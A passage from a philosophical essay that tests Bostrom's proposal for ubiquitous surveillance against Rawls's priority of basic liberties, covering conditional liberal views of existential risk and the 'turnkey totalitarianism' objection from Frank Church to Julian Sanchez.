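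He also assumed that, under reasonably favourable conditions, some workable arrangement protects the central range of every basic liberty at once. He said that the historical experience of democratic institutions suggests this, though it doesn't follow from his conception of the person. No democracy in that history had to deal with citizens who could each kill millions. If a weapon gave citizens that power, there might be no arrangement that could protect both everyone's life and everyone's private conversations. A conditional liberal would say that the priority of liberty then lapses because survival comes first.

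### Rawls's tests for limiting a liberty

In section 34 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that a government may limit liberty of conscience only to protect public order and security, which people need whatever their aims or religious duties are. The government must reasonably expect that not limiting this liberty would damage public order, and it must base this expectation on "evidence and ways of reasoning acceptable to all", by which Rawls meant ordinary observation, common sense and uncontroversial science. The damage must not be "merely possible or in certain cases even probable, but reasonably certain or imminent".

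The vulnerable world hypothesis does not meet this standard at present, since even Bostrom regards its truth as an open question. In the easy-nukes story, the standard would be met once a few cities had been destroyed. A distant danger could also meet it, because Rawls wrote "reasonably certain *or* imminent". The test therefore allows some limits on liberty for the sake of security, but mainly it puts a heavy burden of proof on the government. The government could hardly meet that burden for a system built as a precaution against unknown inventions.

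The test for political speech is even stricter. Rawls developed it by criticizing a formula the Supreme Court adopted in *Dennis v. United States*, a 1951 case about leaders of the Communist Party. Under that formula, courts ask whether the "gravity of the 'evil'", discounted by its improbability, justifies the invasion of free speech. Rawls said the formula read like a maxim of decision theory. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths the same as a certain thousand deaths, so a remote danger can justify censorship if it is large enough.

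Bostrom's argument has much the same form. He writes that the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Since the possible loss is enormous, even a modest probability gives a strong reason. A strict liberal objects to using the probability of a loss multiplied by its size to decide whether to restrict basic liberties, whatever the numbers are.

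Rawls proposed that a government may restrict the content of political speech only in a constitutional crisis in which "free political institutions cannot effectively operate or take the required ...". Officials must be able to argue this from specific facts, and it isn't enough to say that there is a grave danger and that they are dealing with it. The evil they want to prevent must be the loss of freedom of thought or other basic liberties, and there must be no other way to prevent it.

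Rawls thought that the United States had never been in a crisis of this kind, even in 1862–64, when it held free elections during a civil war. (Those years are a less comfortable example for freedom from arbitrary arrest. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, which lets a prisoner ask a court to review their detention.)

The Panopticon fits this test badly. Before an attack, parliaments still sit, courts hear cases and elections take place, so it is hard to argue that free institutions have stopped working. An advocate could reply that these institutions cannot "preserve themselves" without surveillance, and that this is enough to count as a crisis. But Rawls had in mind a more or less temporary suspension of democratic institutions, which would end when they could work again. The Panopticon would have to run for as long as the weapon remained easy to make. Since people do not forget how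 to make weapons, this emergency power would have no foreseeable end and would in effect be a new constitution.

One of Rawls's supporting arguments fails in a vulnerable world. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court warned that a single revolutionary spark might start a sweeping fire. Rawls answered that a moderately well-governed democracy is not so fragile. Like John Locke, he believed that people do not revolt unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time and see no other remedy. This is plausible for revolutions, which need many people, but a member of the apocalyptic residual needs neither a just grievance nor followers. If such a person had a sufficiently destructive weapon, society would be about as fragile as the Court feared in *Gitlow*, though the danger would come from the weapon rather than from revolutionary writing.

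### The Panopticon, one liberty at a time

A defender of the freedom tag can start by denying that it takes away any liberty, because the wearer may still say, join and believe whatever she likes. Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. A rich woman and a poor one have the same right to publish a newspaper, but only the rich one can afford to. Perhaps the tag lowers the worth of people's liberties without taking any of them away.

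This defence doesn't fit Rawls's account of liberty very well. He described a liberty by saying who is free, what constraints they are free from, and what they are free to do. The constraints can include pressure from other people's opinions as well as legal prohibitions. He also held that people have a basic liberty only if the government has a legal duty not to obstruct them. A poor woman lacks the means to use her freedom, whereas the government itself puts the microphone around the wearer's neck. So someone who keeps quiet because an official may be listening has lost more than the worth of her freedom of speech.

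Surveillance would harm public speech least, because the tag forbids no doctrine and a speaker at a rally wants a large audience. It would do more damage earlier, when a few people who are angry with the government meet in a kitchen to decide whether to hold a rally. Rawls would protect even their advocacy of revolution, unless it incited imminent violence and was likely to produce it. Software looking for preparations for violence would often flag this kind of talk. A freedom officer would then have to listen to the conversation, even if it was protected, to decide whether it was advocacy or incitement.

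The state might also want to censor instructions for making a weapon. A strict liberal can probably accept this as one of the special cases in which Rawls allowed restraint before publication, because a recipe for a pathogen adds little to debate about justice. The distinction between such instructions and political speech is not always clear, since the hydrogen-bomb article in *The Progressive* was both a technical disclosure and a political protest.

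Association and conscience would suffer more. Rawls placed the internal life of religious associations and the freedom to choose one's religious affiliation within the central range of liberty of conscience. If a Catholic priest and a penitent both wear microphones during confession, the priest can no longer promise secrecy, so the state has changed the rite even though no law mentions it. A trade union planning a strike or a party choosing its candidate would have a similar problem.

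The state could exempt churches and party offices from monitoring. But if the monitoring had to stop nearly every attack, the exemption would defeat it, because a plotter could avoid being monitored by founding a church. Under the public-order test, the government would have to show that the exemption itself made serious damage reasonably certain. It could perhaps show this in a world of easy nukes, but not today.

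Whether the freedom tag violates the integrity of the person is harder to decide. Bostrom compares it to the ankle tags that some countries use as an alternative to prison, and having to wear the freedom tag for life treats every citizen rather like an offender on release. But the tag causes no pain, and the wearer can go anywhere and take any job. It does not closely resemble slavery or serfdom, Rawls's clearest examples of violations. It might count as psychological oppression, but that depends on how people react to constant monitoring. The recording of conversations is probably a stronger ground for objecting than the physical device.

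Arrest on weak evidence is the clearest violation. Bostrom mentions that states without universal monitoring might try jailing anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He lists this as an extreme measure and does not recommend it. For a city of a million people, a 1 per cent chance of total destruction means 10,000 expected deaths, so the case for jailing the person is strong if only expected deaths count. But at that threshold, as many as 99 out of every 100 prisoners would be innocent people jailed because of what others with similar indicators might do.

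Liberals accept quarantine, which also confines people who have done nothing wrong, sometimes on a fairly low probability that they are infected. But quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, and a test or the passing of time can end it. No test can show that a person will never decide to destroy a city, so preventive detention could last for life. Bostrom's milder alternative, which keeps people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment, would be much easier to defend because it might limit their choice of career but wouldn't restrict the rest of their lives.

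### Watching everyone equally

Everyone in the Panopticon wears the tag, which is one feature that might appeal to a Rawlsian. The government does not single out a religion or an ethnic group, and the legislators who vote for the system have to live under it.

The first principle requires more than equality, however. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls said that a society violates the principle if some people have less liberty than others, or if everyone has less than they should. Equal monitoring prevents only the first kind of violation. If equality were enough, a state could abolish freedom of conscience for everyone and still satisfy the principle.

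Formally equal monitoring may also affect people very unequally. Rawls discussed a related problem when he defended limits on election spending, which he counted as regulations of political speech. He accepted these limits on three conditions. First, they must not restrict what people say or favour any doctrine. Second, they must not place an undue burden on any political group. He suggested that limits on political speech in certain public places might do this to poorer groups, who cannot afford other ways to be heard. Third, they must suit their purpose, which they no longer do once people know of a considerably less restrictive alternative that would work equally well.

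The tag would probably fail the condition about burdens, because a dissident or a member of a widely despised sect may have much more to fear from being overheard by an official than a supporter of the governing party does. Whether it would also fail the condition about alternatives depends on how effective targeted monitoring is.

Bostrom's milder option of tagging only people who cause particular concern would spare most of the population, but it would openly give some citizens less liberty than others. Rawls allowed this kind of unequal treatment for intolerant sects. He held that a tolerant majority may limit such a sect's freedom if it sincerely and reasonably believes that its own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. But he held that only the liberty of the intolerant may be limited, and that the state may not suppress some people's liberties simply to create greater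 liberty for others.

His position resembles the ordinary rule of self-defence, under which a person may use force against an attacker but not against everyone in the street. It works well when the attacker is known, but in the plague case nobody knows who the 60 plotters are. A strict liberal would then prefer rules on dangerous activities, such as requiring anyone who buys a DNA synthesizer to register. These rules apply equally to everyone and do not involve monitoring people's homes or confessions.

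### Evidence that the public cannot see

Rawls's demand for evidence acceptable to all is especially hard for Bostrom to meet, because a government may be unable to explain some dangers in public without spreading them, as in the easy-nukes story.

Rawls explained the demand by comparing several defenders of intolerance. Thomas Aquinas justified the death penalty for heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith, which is the life of the soul, is worse than counterfeiting money. Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau also refused to tolerate certain groups, but because they expected them to threaten civil order. Rawls thought more historical experience would have shown Locke and Rousseau that they were mistaken about the facts. Experience could not have corrected Aquinas's premise, because it was a matter of faith.

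A secret scientific finding falls between these cases. It rests on evidence that any competent person would accept, so in one sense it satisfies Rawls's standard. But citizens who cannot see the evidence, much like the heretics, cannot show that the government has made a mistake. Rawls also described the standard as reliance on what everyone can establish and know, and he worried that any other standard would privilege some people's views. If the standard requires evidence that everyone can establish and know, secret evidence could never justify limiting a basic liberty.

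The stricter reading seems too strict, since a government might know of a danger that it cannot safely describe. But it could often describe more than it would like to. Officials can say that certain kinds of work on viruses could lead to a pandemic without publishing a genetic sequence. Bostrom's paper warns about biological weapons without giving instructions for making them. The hard cases are those where even naming the field would help an attacker.

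For those cases, a government might submit its evidence to a court whose judges have security clearance. This would be a real check if the judges could refuse permission, had independent scientists to advise them, and heard from a lawyer with full access to the evidence who argued against the government. Even so, citizens would have to trust a conclusion they could not examine, and judges who reviewed secret threats for years might come to see the world as the security services do.

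A citizen jury would come closer to Rawls's idea, because its members would bring ordinary ways of reasoning to the evidence and then return to ordinary life. Bostrom proposes something like this for individual cases, with a panel of 100 citizens voting on suspicious clips, though they might not be able to tell why a clip was suspicious unless someone explained the weapon to them. A jury could also decide whether the danger justified the system at all.

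A larger jury would be more representative, but his own argument about secrets implies that it would also be more likely to leak. If each juror has a 1 per cent chance of leaking what they learn, a jury of 12 has about an 11 per cent chance of a leak, and a jury of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance. If a new jury of 12 reviewed the evidence every year, the chance of a leak within ten years would be about 70 per cent.

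A government could reduce the problem by publishing everything else, including how often the software raises a false alarm, how many people the police have stopped or detained, and when the law will expire unless parliament renews it. None of this would help an attacker much. Citizens could then judge whether the system was harming innocent people and whether officials were using it for other purposes, though they still could not assess the danger for themselves.

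These measures only partly meet Rawls's standard. The standard is hardest to meet before any attack, when Bostrom most wants governments to act and when they may be the only ones with the evidence.

### Small losses and large risks

Suppose a state could reduce the chance of a civilization-ending plague from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by recording one private conversation of each citizen and deleting the recording after a day. If privacy in conversation is part of a basic liberty and safety from the plague is only a matter of general welfare, then a lexical rule forbids the recording. Almost nobody would accept that prohibition. Absolute priorities tend to give absurd results when a tiny loss of the favoured good would avert an enormous loss of something else.

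H. L. A. Hart challenged the reasoning behind the priority of liberty in his 1973 review. Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty*, a course handout, quotes his comparison of the worst positions a person could end up in. Without the priority rule, the worst-off person longs to use the political liberties that society gave up for extra wealth and cares nothing for that wealth. With the rule, the worst-off person is at the bottom of the economy and would gladly give up those liberties to become less poor. Cautious people who know nothing about their own preferences cannot easily tell which position is worse.

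Hart's challenge is stronger when liberty is weighed against safety instead of wealth. Without the priority of liberty, the unlucky person might be a devout or eccentric woman who can never again speak in private. With it, that person might be dying in an epidemic that the state could have prevented. Most people would rather be the woman under surveillance. But surveillance looks worse if innocent people might also be imprisoned for life or a tyrant might take control of the Panopticon, so the comparison does not establish Bostrom's view either.

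Rawls's original argument for the priority of liberty also does little to support it when the threat is a plague. In a passage from the 1971 edition that Pomona College quotes, he argued that as a society grows richer, further wealth meets only less urgent wants, while people care more about their liberties, so beyond some point it becomes irrational to accept less liberty for more material means. This is a reasonable argument about wealth, but the need to avoid death in an epidemic does not become less urgent as people get richer, so the argument gives no reason to rank liberty above safety from mass death.

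In 1981 Rawls responded to Hart by changing the basis of liberty's priority from rational interests alone to a conception of citizens as free and equal people who have the two capacities and cooperate on terms of mutual respect. He also stressed that priority belongs to the basic liberties as a family, not to any single one. Lawmakers may adjust these liberties to one another, and they may restrict one when this is necessary to prevent a greater and more significant loss to the basic liberties.

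This reply removes much of the absurdity. People who die in a plague lose all their liberties, so a lawmaker could treat the single recorded conversation as a small adjustment that protects the whole family of basic liberties. A strict liberal also need not object to airport scanners, because they barely affect the central range of any basic liberty.

But the reply can easily permit too much. If every threat to life counts as a threat to liberty, then so do ordinary murders and road deaths. The Panopticon's usefulness against everyday crime would then be an argument for it even if there were no black ball. To avoid this, a strict liberal has to insist on the rest of Rawls's conditions: the loss must be reasonably certain, the measure must be necessary, and the central ranges of the basic liberties must survive as far as possible.

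Uncertainty causes a further problem, because Rawls wrote about preventing a loss, not reducing its probability. If any chance of losing a basic liberty took priority over all other goods, a government would have to spend its whole budget on reducing even a tiny risk of wrongful arrest, leaving nothing for schools. A strict liberal can avoid this by counting only risks above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and society faces ten independent dangers, each with a 4 per cent chance of causing devastation. None of them counts, yet the chance that at least one causes devastation is about one in three.

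The natural repair is to judge the dangers together. This moves the strict liberal closer to Bostrom, who argues for a general defence against many possible inventions rather than any particular one. It also favours liberty, because if lawmakers must add up small dangers, they must also add up small intrusions, and ten modest surveillance laws could together amount to a Panopticon. Rawls already required this, since he held that people should assess the basic liberties as one system, though he admitted that doing so requires some balancing and judgment.

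Davenport would weaken the priority of liberty itself. He argues that a theory can forbid sacrificing any person for the benefit of others without also ranking liberties absolutely above social and economic goods. Readers of Rawls often conflate these two ideas, the first of which Rawls tried to capture through the original position. Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Davenport prefers a "conditional priority", and he objects that Rawls's constitution gives democratic debate too little influence over how far each liberty extends.

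A liberal who took this route could refuse to jail a hundred innocent people for every plotter and still accept the one recorded conversation. But citizens or their representatives would then have to decide how much loss of liberty a given risk justifies. Rawls gave a short list of liberties strict priority partly to avoid this kind of open-ended balancing.

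## The conditional liberal view: liberty depends on survival

Davenport would weaken the priority of liberty at all times. Other liberals would keep it in ordinary times but think that a serious danger to humanity's survival changes what justice requires, because people must be alive to exercise their liberties. Porter and Gibbons argue for a view of this kind from Rawls's premises, but the liberty they are willing to give up is the equal right to vote and hold office, not privacy.

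### The argument from the original position

Porter and Gibbons define an existential risk as the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise Rawls's two capacities. Extinction would do this, and so would a worldwide dystopia that nobody could escape. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk over the next century is about 1 in 6. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

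1. People in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that made an existential catastrophe more likely. People in the original position would therefore care greatly about this risk.
3. Most existential risks are remote, individually improbable and hard to understand. Democracies tend to handle such problems badly, because voters gain little from studying politics or reasoning carefully about it, and politicians want visible results before the next election.
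4. Some other system that respects liberal rights might do better. Nobody knows which one, since societies have tried so few of them.
5. So people in the original position have some reason not to make equal political liberty a requirement of justice.

They would instead permit "political experimentalism", in which a society might choose legislators by lot or give better-informed citizens more influence. Any such system would still have to meet all Rawls's other requirements, including liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity.

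Porter and Gibbons support the second step with a principle that Rawls mentioned only briefly, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). It ranks above even the first principle and requires a society to meet its citizens' basic needs, at least to the extent necessary for them to understand and use their rights. An existential catastrophe would destroy both the means of life and life itself. If preventing one falls under the basic-needs principle, survival is more than a matter of general welfare, and a strict liberal can't dismiss it as the wrong kind of reason.

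It isn't clear that the principle extends to a risk of catastrophe. A starving person has an unmet need now, whereas someone who faces a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe may have everything she needs today. But Porter and Gibbons claim only that the risk gives people in the original position a significant reason, so they don't need to give survival absolute priority.

### Objections to giving up equal votes

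A defender of Rawls could reply that citizens of a just society would be wiser than real voters. Porter and Gibbons answer that Rawls expected even those citizens to have limited knowledge and biased judgment, which he regarded as part of people's natural situation. A defender could also argue that the constitution could deal with existential risk through courts or supermajority rules, without giving up democracy. Porter and Gibbons answer that democratic constitutions already differ widely, yet most democracies do next to nothing about such risks.

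Defenders of democracy also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a large group voting independently will probably be right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. With 1,001 voters, the majority has about a 90 per cent chance of being right if each voter has a 52 per cent chance, but only about a 10 per cent chance if each has a 48 per cent chance. Porter and Gibbons think voters are often more likely to be wrong than right. They similarly worry that reforms such as youth quotas or an ombudsman for future generations might make voters care more about the future without helping them understand it.

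Schmidt and Barrett (2023), however, report in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Porter and Gibbons would reply that most existing non-democracies are authoritarian, so the correlation is weak evidence about a liberal system without equal votes. That is fair, but it also means that their alternative has no track record.

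They admit that their reason may not be decisive. In particular, they don't try to answer what they consider Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty, which is that it supports citizens' self-respect.

### Why this does not license the Panopticon

The Panopticon is close to the reverse of what Porter and Gibbons propose. Everyone in it could keep an equal vote but lose private conversation, confidential worship and the freedom to plan a strike without being overheard. Even if accepted in full, their argument gives no reason to accept the freedom tag, because any system they permit must protect the liberties that the tag threatens.

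They do allow that if other requirements of Rawls's principles also hinder the prevention of existential catastrophe, people in the original position may have reason to reject those too. An advocate of the Panopticon would therefore also need to show that private life hinders prevention and that no milder measure would remove the obstacle. Bostrom's argument by elimination would establish both points if it succeeded.

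The advocate must also show that the people making the exchange would accept it. Rawls allowed unequal political liberty only if those with less of it would accept this in return for greater protection of their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons think their proposal could meet this condition, partly because Rawls considered political liberty subordinate to the other freedoms. Liberty of conscience is one of those freedoms, so giving it up would require a much larger gain in safety.

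Porter and Gibbons support their doubts about democracy with decades of research on voters' ignorance. An advocate of ubiquitous surveillance would need comparable evidence about privacy. Copying the form of their argument and saying that privacy may not always minimize existential risk would not be enough, because the same is true of almost every liberty. Free movement doesn't always minimize the risk of a pandemic, for example, and jury trials don't always prevent bombings.

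Experimentalism also suits a worldwide system poorly. A city could choose its council by lot for ten years and return to elections if the results were bad. Bostrom's surveillance would have to operate in almost every country, leaving almost none unmonitored for comparison. A local trial could measure how many innocent people the software flagged, but it could hardly show whether the system would stop an attack that happens once in a century.

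### Whether the danger suspends the priority of liberty

Existential risk might justify surveillance more directly. Rawls gave liberty priority only under reasonably favourable conditions, and one might say that a society in danger of destruction doesn't have them.

Porter and Gibbons reject this. Rawls thought that reasonably favourable conditions existed in the United States, even though he knew about the threat of nuclear war, which his country had failed to minimize and had arguably made worse. If a danger of that size suspended the priority of liberty, his theory would not apply to the modern democracies for which he wrote it.

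The nuclear precedent shows that the size of a danger isn't enough to suspend liberty's priority, but it doesn't settle whether that priority holds when a liberty contributes to the danger. Bugging American homes would have done little to prevent a Soviet missile launch, so Rawls didn't have to choose between private conversation and protection from nuclear war. With a home-made plague, the danger comes from private citizens, and their privacy may hide it.

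In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), the political theorist Ross Mittiga gives safety a larger role. He distinguishes "foundational legitimacy", a government's ability to keep its citizens safe, from "contingent legitimacy", which depends on using power in ways that citizens can accept. A government normally needs both. If they conflict in an emergency, he thinks safety comes first, citing the limits on movement and meetings that democracies imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic. He adds that a government must also be able to protect its citizens in the future. That could justify some precautions against weapons that don't exist yet.

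But Mittiga limits emergency powers. They must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of ending the crisis, and go no further than the crisis requires. A government also can't claim them against a danger it is causing. He says Chile's government could not legitimately impose martial law during the 2019 protests, because police violence was the real source of the threat.

It would be hard to call a vulnerable world an emergency, since the danger could last for generations. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, oppose authoritarian rule as a response to climate change and argue that climate change is not an emergency, since it is neither sudden nor temporary. Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies with the case of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless governments spend decades preparing. He thinks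 this would be an emergency, though it is neither sudden nor brief.

He is probably right about the word, but Lazar and Wallace make the practical point that a parliament with decades to act has time to make ordinary laws. Legislators could likewise debate much of the preparation against a black ball under normal procedures, including laboratory rules, vaccine factories and even the construction of a monitoring system. Emergency powers would be needed, if at all, for the days after a weapon appeared.

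Rawls's proviso permits limits on liberty only as a step towards ending those limits. A government that relied on it to justify monitoring would therefore also have to work on defences, such as faster vaccine development, that would eventually make the monitoring unnecessary.

### The risk to people in other countries

Liberals generally let people risk their own lives but not other people's. A country's citizens might vote to keep their privacy and accept a higher risk of a plague, but a plague would also kill foreigners, who had no vote and gained nothing from the decision.

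The conditional liberal's best argument for surveillance is probably that exposure to risk makes people less free, because it appeals to liberty itself. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt 2023) draws on the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti's view that imposing a risk on someone reduces their freedom even if no harm follows. If a woman has decided to play Russian roulette with her husband while he sleeps, he is already less free, because he is less likely to be able to carry out his plans. Similarly, a country that refuses monitoring may protect its own citizens' liberty but reduce everyone else's by exposing them to risk.

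What this argument justifies depends on what other countries do. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be attackers in the world, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and that one success would be catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is then more than 99.9 per cent, and a country that stopped all 60 of its own attackers would reduce it by only about 0.002 percentage points. If every other country had already stopped its attackers, the same 60 people would create a risk of about 6 per cent. Foreigners therefore have a strong complaint against a country that refuses to act when all the others have acted, but almost none if no other country has. The argument favours a treaty under which each country's duties depend on the others' compliance, and it gives no country much reason to build a Panopticon alone.

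Rawls's account of international justice, *The Law of Peoples* (1999), offers limited support even for pressure on the last country. It requires peoples to respect one another's independence, keep their treaties, honour human rights and go to war only in self-defence, though it allows intervention in grave cases of human rights abuse. Rawls allowed coercion against "outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate human rights, but a democracy does not become one by refusing to record its citizens' conversations. He also rejected world government, which he expected to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

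Rawls accepted international organizations with authority over particular matters, so a body that inspected laboratories could fit his scheme. His list of human rights also includes security of life, which might imply that a state must prevent mass killings launched from its territory. Porter and Gibbons suggest that the danger may require changes to his international theory, since every existential risk crosses borders.

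In the same book, Rawls made his most drastic exception for survival. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, he accepted that the normal ban on attacking civilians could be lifted in a "supreme emergency". He thought Britain's bombing of German cities was arguably justifiable while Britain stood alone against Nazi Germany and had no other means of resisting it. This period ran from the fall of France in June 1940 until at least the point in 1941 when the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault. The bombing of Dresden in February 1945 came much too late to qualify, and he thought the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was a grave wrong.

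Rawls's supreme emergency exemption gives almost no support to a permanent surveillance system built against an unknown weapon, even though it can excuse killing civilians, which is worse than recording them. Rawls required confidence that the bombing would do substantial good, and he ruled it out for a doubtful or marginal gain. Britain also faced a known enemy, and in his clearest case the exemption lasted little more than a year. The exemption could perhaps cover intense surveillance in the months after several cities had burned.

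### The freedom of people not yet born

Future people have no vote either, and a catastrophe could prevent them from existing. Schmidt argues that liberals should care about future people's freedom for the same reasons they care about freedom now. Germany's Constitutional Court applied a similar idea in 2021 when it ruled against a climate law that left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to later years. On this view, limiting liberty now can protect liberty later.

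This view could become dangerous once future people are counted. Schmidt and Barrett cite a cautious estimate of about 10,000 future people for each person alive today. Suppose a surveillance system cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and restricted only the present generation. Simply adding up freedom across generations would favour the system even if it took away all of the present generation's freedom, because so many more people would probably get to live freely later.

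The sum changes if the surveillance is permanent. Each later generation then loses freedom too, and the size of the future no longer favours either side. The system would increase expected freedom only if it cost each person less than about 9 per cent of their freedom. For the Panopticon, this is the more relevant calculation. (It is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to put a percentage on what the freedom tag takes away, and Rawls denied that liberty is a quantity to maximize.)

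Schmidt expects few conflicts between present and future freedom, for two reasons. First, institutions tend to persist, so he thinks the best route to a free future is through freedom now rather than an "autocratic detour". Second, he expects most measures against catastrophic risk to protect present people's freedom too, as preventing a pandemic would prevent lockdowns. That expectation is plausible for vaccines and arms control, but much less so for ubiquitous surveillance, which restricts freedom now and might be difficult to remove.

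Schmidt and Barrett also question whether high stakes can make a government's power legitimate. Many philosophers agree that a state can lose legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy just by doing enough good. Schmidt and Barrett add that a perpetual state of emergency should worry anyone who cares about the long-term future, because bad values or bad rulers could become permanent.

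*Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin 2024) considers exceptional measures taken by citizens. Theories of climate justice set limits on warming that are far stricter than avoiding extinction requires, so extinction would not be an issue if everyone complied. Governments have not complied, and McLaughlin thinks the scale of the danger may help to justify protest that goes beyond ordinary civil disobedience, such as damaging polluters' property. He also warns that an appeal to extinction can look like a "blank cheque".

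Governments can draw little support from his discussion. A state that had neglected cheap controls on dangerous DNA orders would have a weak case for demanding microphones in every home, since its own failure would have helped create the emergency. And if the risk of extinction can justify unusual resistance to a negligent government, a surveillance system that made such resistance impossible would remove one of the remedies for that negligence.

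### Conditions for emergency measures

Taken together, these arguments leave a conditional liberal with room for emergency monitoring, but only under conditions that go well beyond the existence of a serious danger:

- Necessity: The government must show that ordinary law and milder measures would fail, including any that it has neglected. It must also show that the monitoring has a reasonable chance of working.
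- Least restriction: Among the measures that would work, legislators must choose the one that interferes least with the basic liberties. They must also confine its use to the danger that justified it, so that a system for finding pathogens doesn't become a way of finding burglars.
- Equal burden: The rules must apply to everyone who has the same access to the danger, including officials, and the state must compensate people whom it wrongly stops or detains.
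- Expiry: The power must end on a fixed date unless legislators renew it on fresh evidence, and the government must then delete the records and dismantle the equipment.

The demands for least restriction and equal burden can conflict. Monitoring only virologists would restrict far fewer people than monitoring everybody, but virologists would carry the whole burden of protecting the public. A liberal can probably accept this if the monitoring stays in the laboratory, because they choose the work, can leave it and can be paid for the inconvenience. Microphones in virologists' homes would be much harder to accept.

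Expiry is the hardest condition to combine with Bostrom's argument, which requires protection for as long as the weapon exists. Suppose legislators vote every two years on whether to renew the monitoring, and each vote has a 10 per cent chance of ending it although the danger continues. The chance that the monitoring lapses within 20 years is then about 65 per cent. Voting every five years would reduce that to about 34 per cent, but it would also let an abusive system run for longer between votes.

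## The turnkey objection: a system built for safety can be used for tyranny

Expiry dates and renewal votes protect people only if the government obeys them. A ruler who can listen to every judge, journalist and member of parliament may find it fairly easy to ignore a vote against renewal. Many critics of mass surveillance therefore worry more about what a later government could do with a system than about what the present one does with it. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". The phrase comes from an American argument about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and that argument began several decades before the phrase appeared.

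### From Frank Church to Bostrom

In 1975 Senator Frank Church of Idaho led a Senate investigation of the US intelligence agencies, which he discussed on television in *Meet the press. August 17, 1975* (NBCUniversal, 1975). Church accepted that the country needed to intercept messages abroad, but warned that the capability "at any time could be turned around on the American people" (Common Dreams, 2013, citing a New York Times report). He said that if a dictator ever took charge, he could use the agencies' technology to "impose total tyranny", and the public would have no way to resist (quoted by the College of Wooster).

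Church argued that a dictator who came to power for other reasons could now do much more. He did not say that the United States was becoming a dictatorship, or that surveillance would produce a dictator.

Julian Sanchez, who wrote about privacy for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later argued in *Architecture Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that technical design often does as much as legal rules to determine how much surveillance happens. He quoted someone at a phone company whose team had set up a web page where police could request customers' GPS locations. The police made 8 million requests in about a year, far more than the team could have answered by hand.

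The word "turnkey" had entered the argument by 2012, when the journalist James Bamford wrote in Wired about a $2 billion data centre that the NSA was building in Utah. EFF, a digital rights group, quoted a former NSA official Bamford had interviewed, who held his thumb and forefinger close together and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". TheBlaze's *New details on NSA's new spy center and secrets from domestic eavesdropping* (2012) identifies him as William Binney. Binney had proposed an automated system for issuing warrants, so he apparently accepted fast electronic surveillance as long as it went through the courts.

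*Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013), published on 9 June 2013, identified Snowden, a contractor, as the person who had leaked the NSA's secret documents to the Guardian. He said in a filmed interview that only policy restrained the agency. According to Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)*, he predicted that a new leader would one day point to some unforeseen threat, "flip the switch" and leave people with "turnkey tyranny". He also worried that officials who came to suspect someone could search years of that person's stored records for something to use against them. A new ruler would therefore inherit records of what people had said while they still trusted the old one.

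A week later Sanchez wrote the passage about compulsory home cameras that Bostrom quotes. Two other Cato writers, Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein, had defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, arguing in part that critics could not cite a single abuse. In the Cato Institute's *A Reply to Epstein & Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program*, Sanchez disputed this and added that nobody could expect a public list of abuses from such a secret programme. But he thought that even a record free of abuse would not settle the matter, because the question was whether building the system gave the government too much control, "whether or not we have problems with the current use of that system".

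Sanchez's post does not contain the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism". The next day, Salon published an article praising him under the title *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013), and Bostrom used the phrase directly after quoting Sanchez. The libertarian writer Max Borders has since credited Sanchez with the phrase in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*.

Church, Snowden and Sanchez made slightly different objections. One can fear that somebody will misuse a surveillance system, that its mere existence makes people less free, or that its misuse could never be undone. Bostrom's replies answer some of these fears much better than others.

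### The risk that somebody turns the key

A small chance of misuse adds up if the system has to last. If each newly elected government has a 1 in 50 chance of being both willing and able to use a Panopticon against its opponents, the chance of at least one such government over 12 four-year terms is about 22 per cent. Bostrom's argument requires protection for as long as the weapon exists, which could be much longer than 48 years.

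A surveillance system could also be misused without a coup. Bostrom grants that people could subvert a well-intentioned project while carrying it out, and that design flaws could appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked as intended might encourage other governments to build their own without the safeguards.

Protection against a home-made plague would require monitoring in almost every country, including those that already have authoritarian governments. Church warned about what could happen if a dictator took power, but in these countries one already has, so the system could be used for tyranny from the start. A treaty that required every state to build a Panopticon would require some of the world's worst governments to improve their surveillance of their own people.

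A defender of the system could answer that a modern dictator doesn't need to inherit one, because phones and street cameras already record a great deal and a determined government could add the rest. That is true, but adding the rest would take time, which people could use to protest, strike, leave the country or vote. Bostrom's case for building early depends on the same delay. He says a reliable system would take many years to build, so a government that waited until a dangerous weapon appeared might not finish in time.

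It also matters how many people a tyrant needs. A secret police force that listens to recordings by hand needs thousands of employees, and some of them may refuse orders or warn their neighbours. In the High-tech Panopticon, software does most of the listening. In a note about rulers who might kill much of their own population to stay in power, Bostrom himself imagines a centralized AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance. He adds that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, since the AI police would keep them in power anyway.

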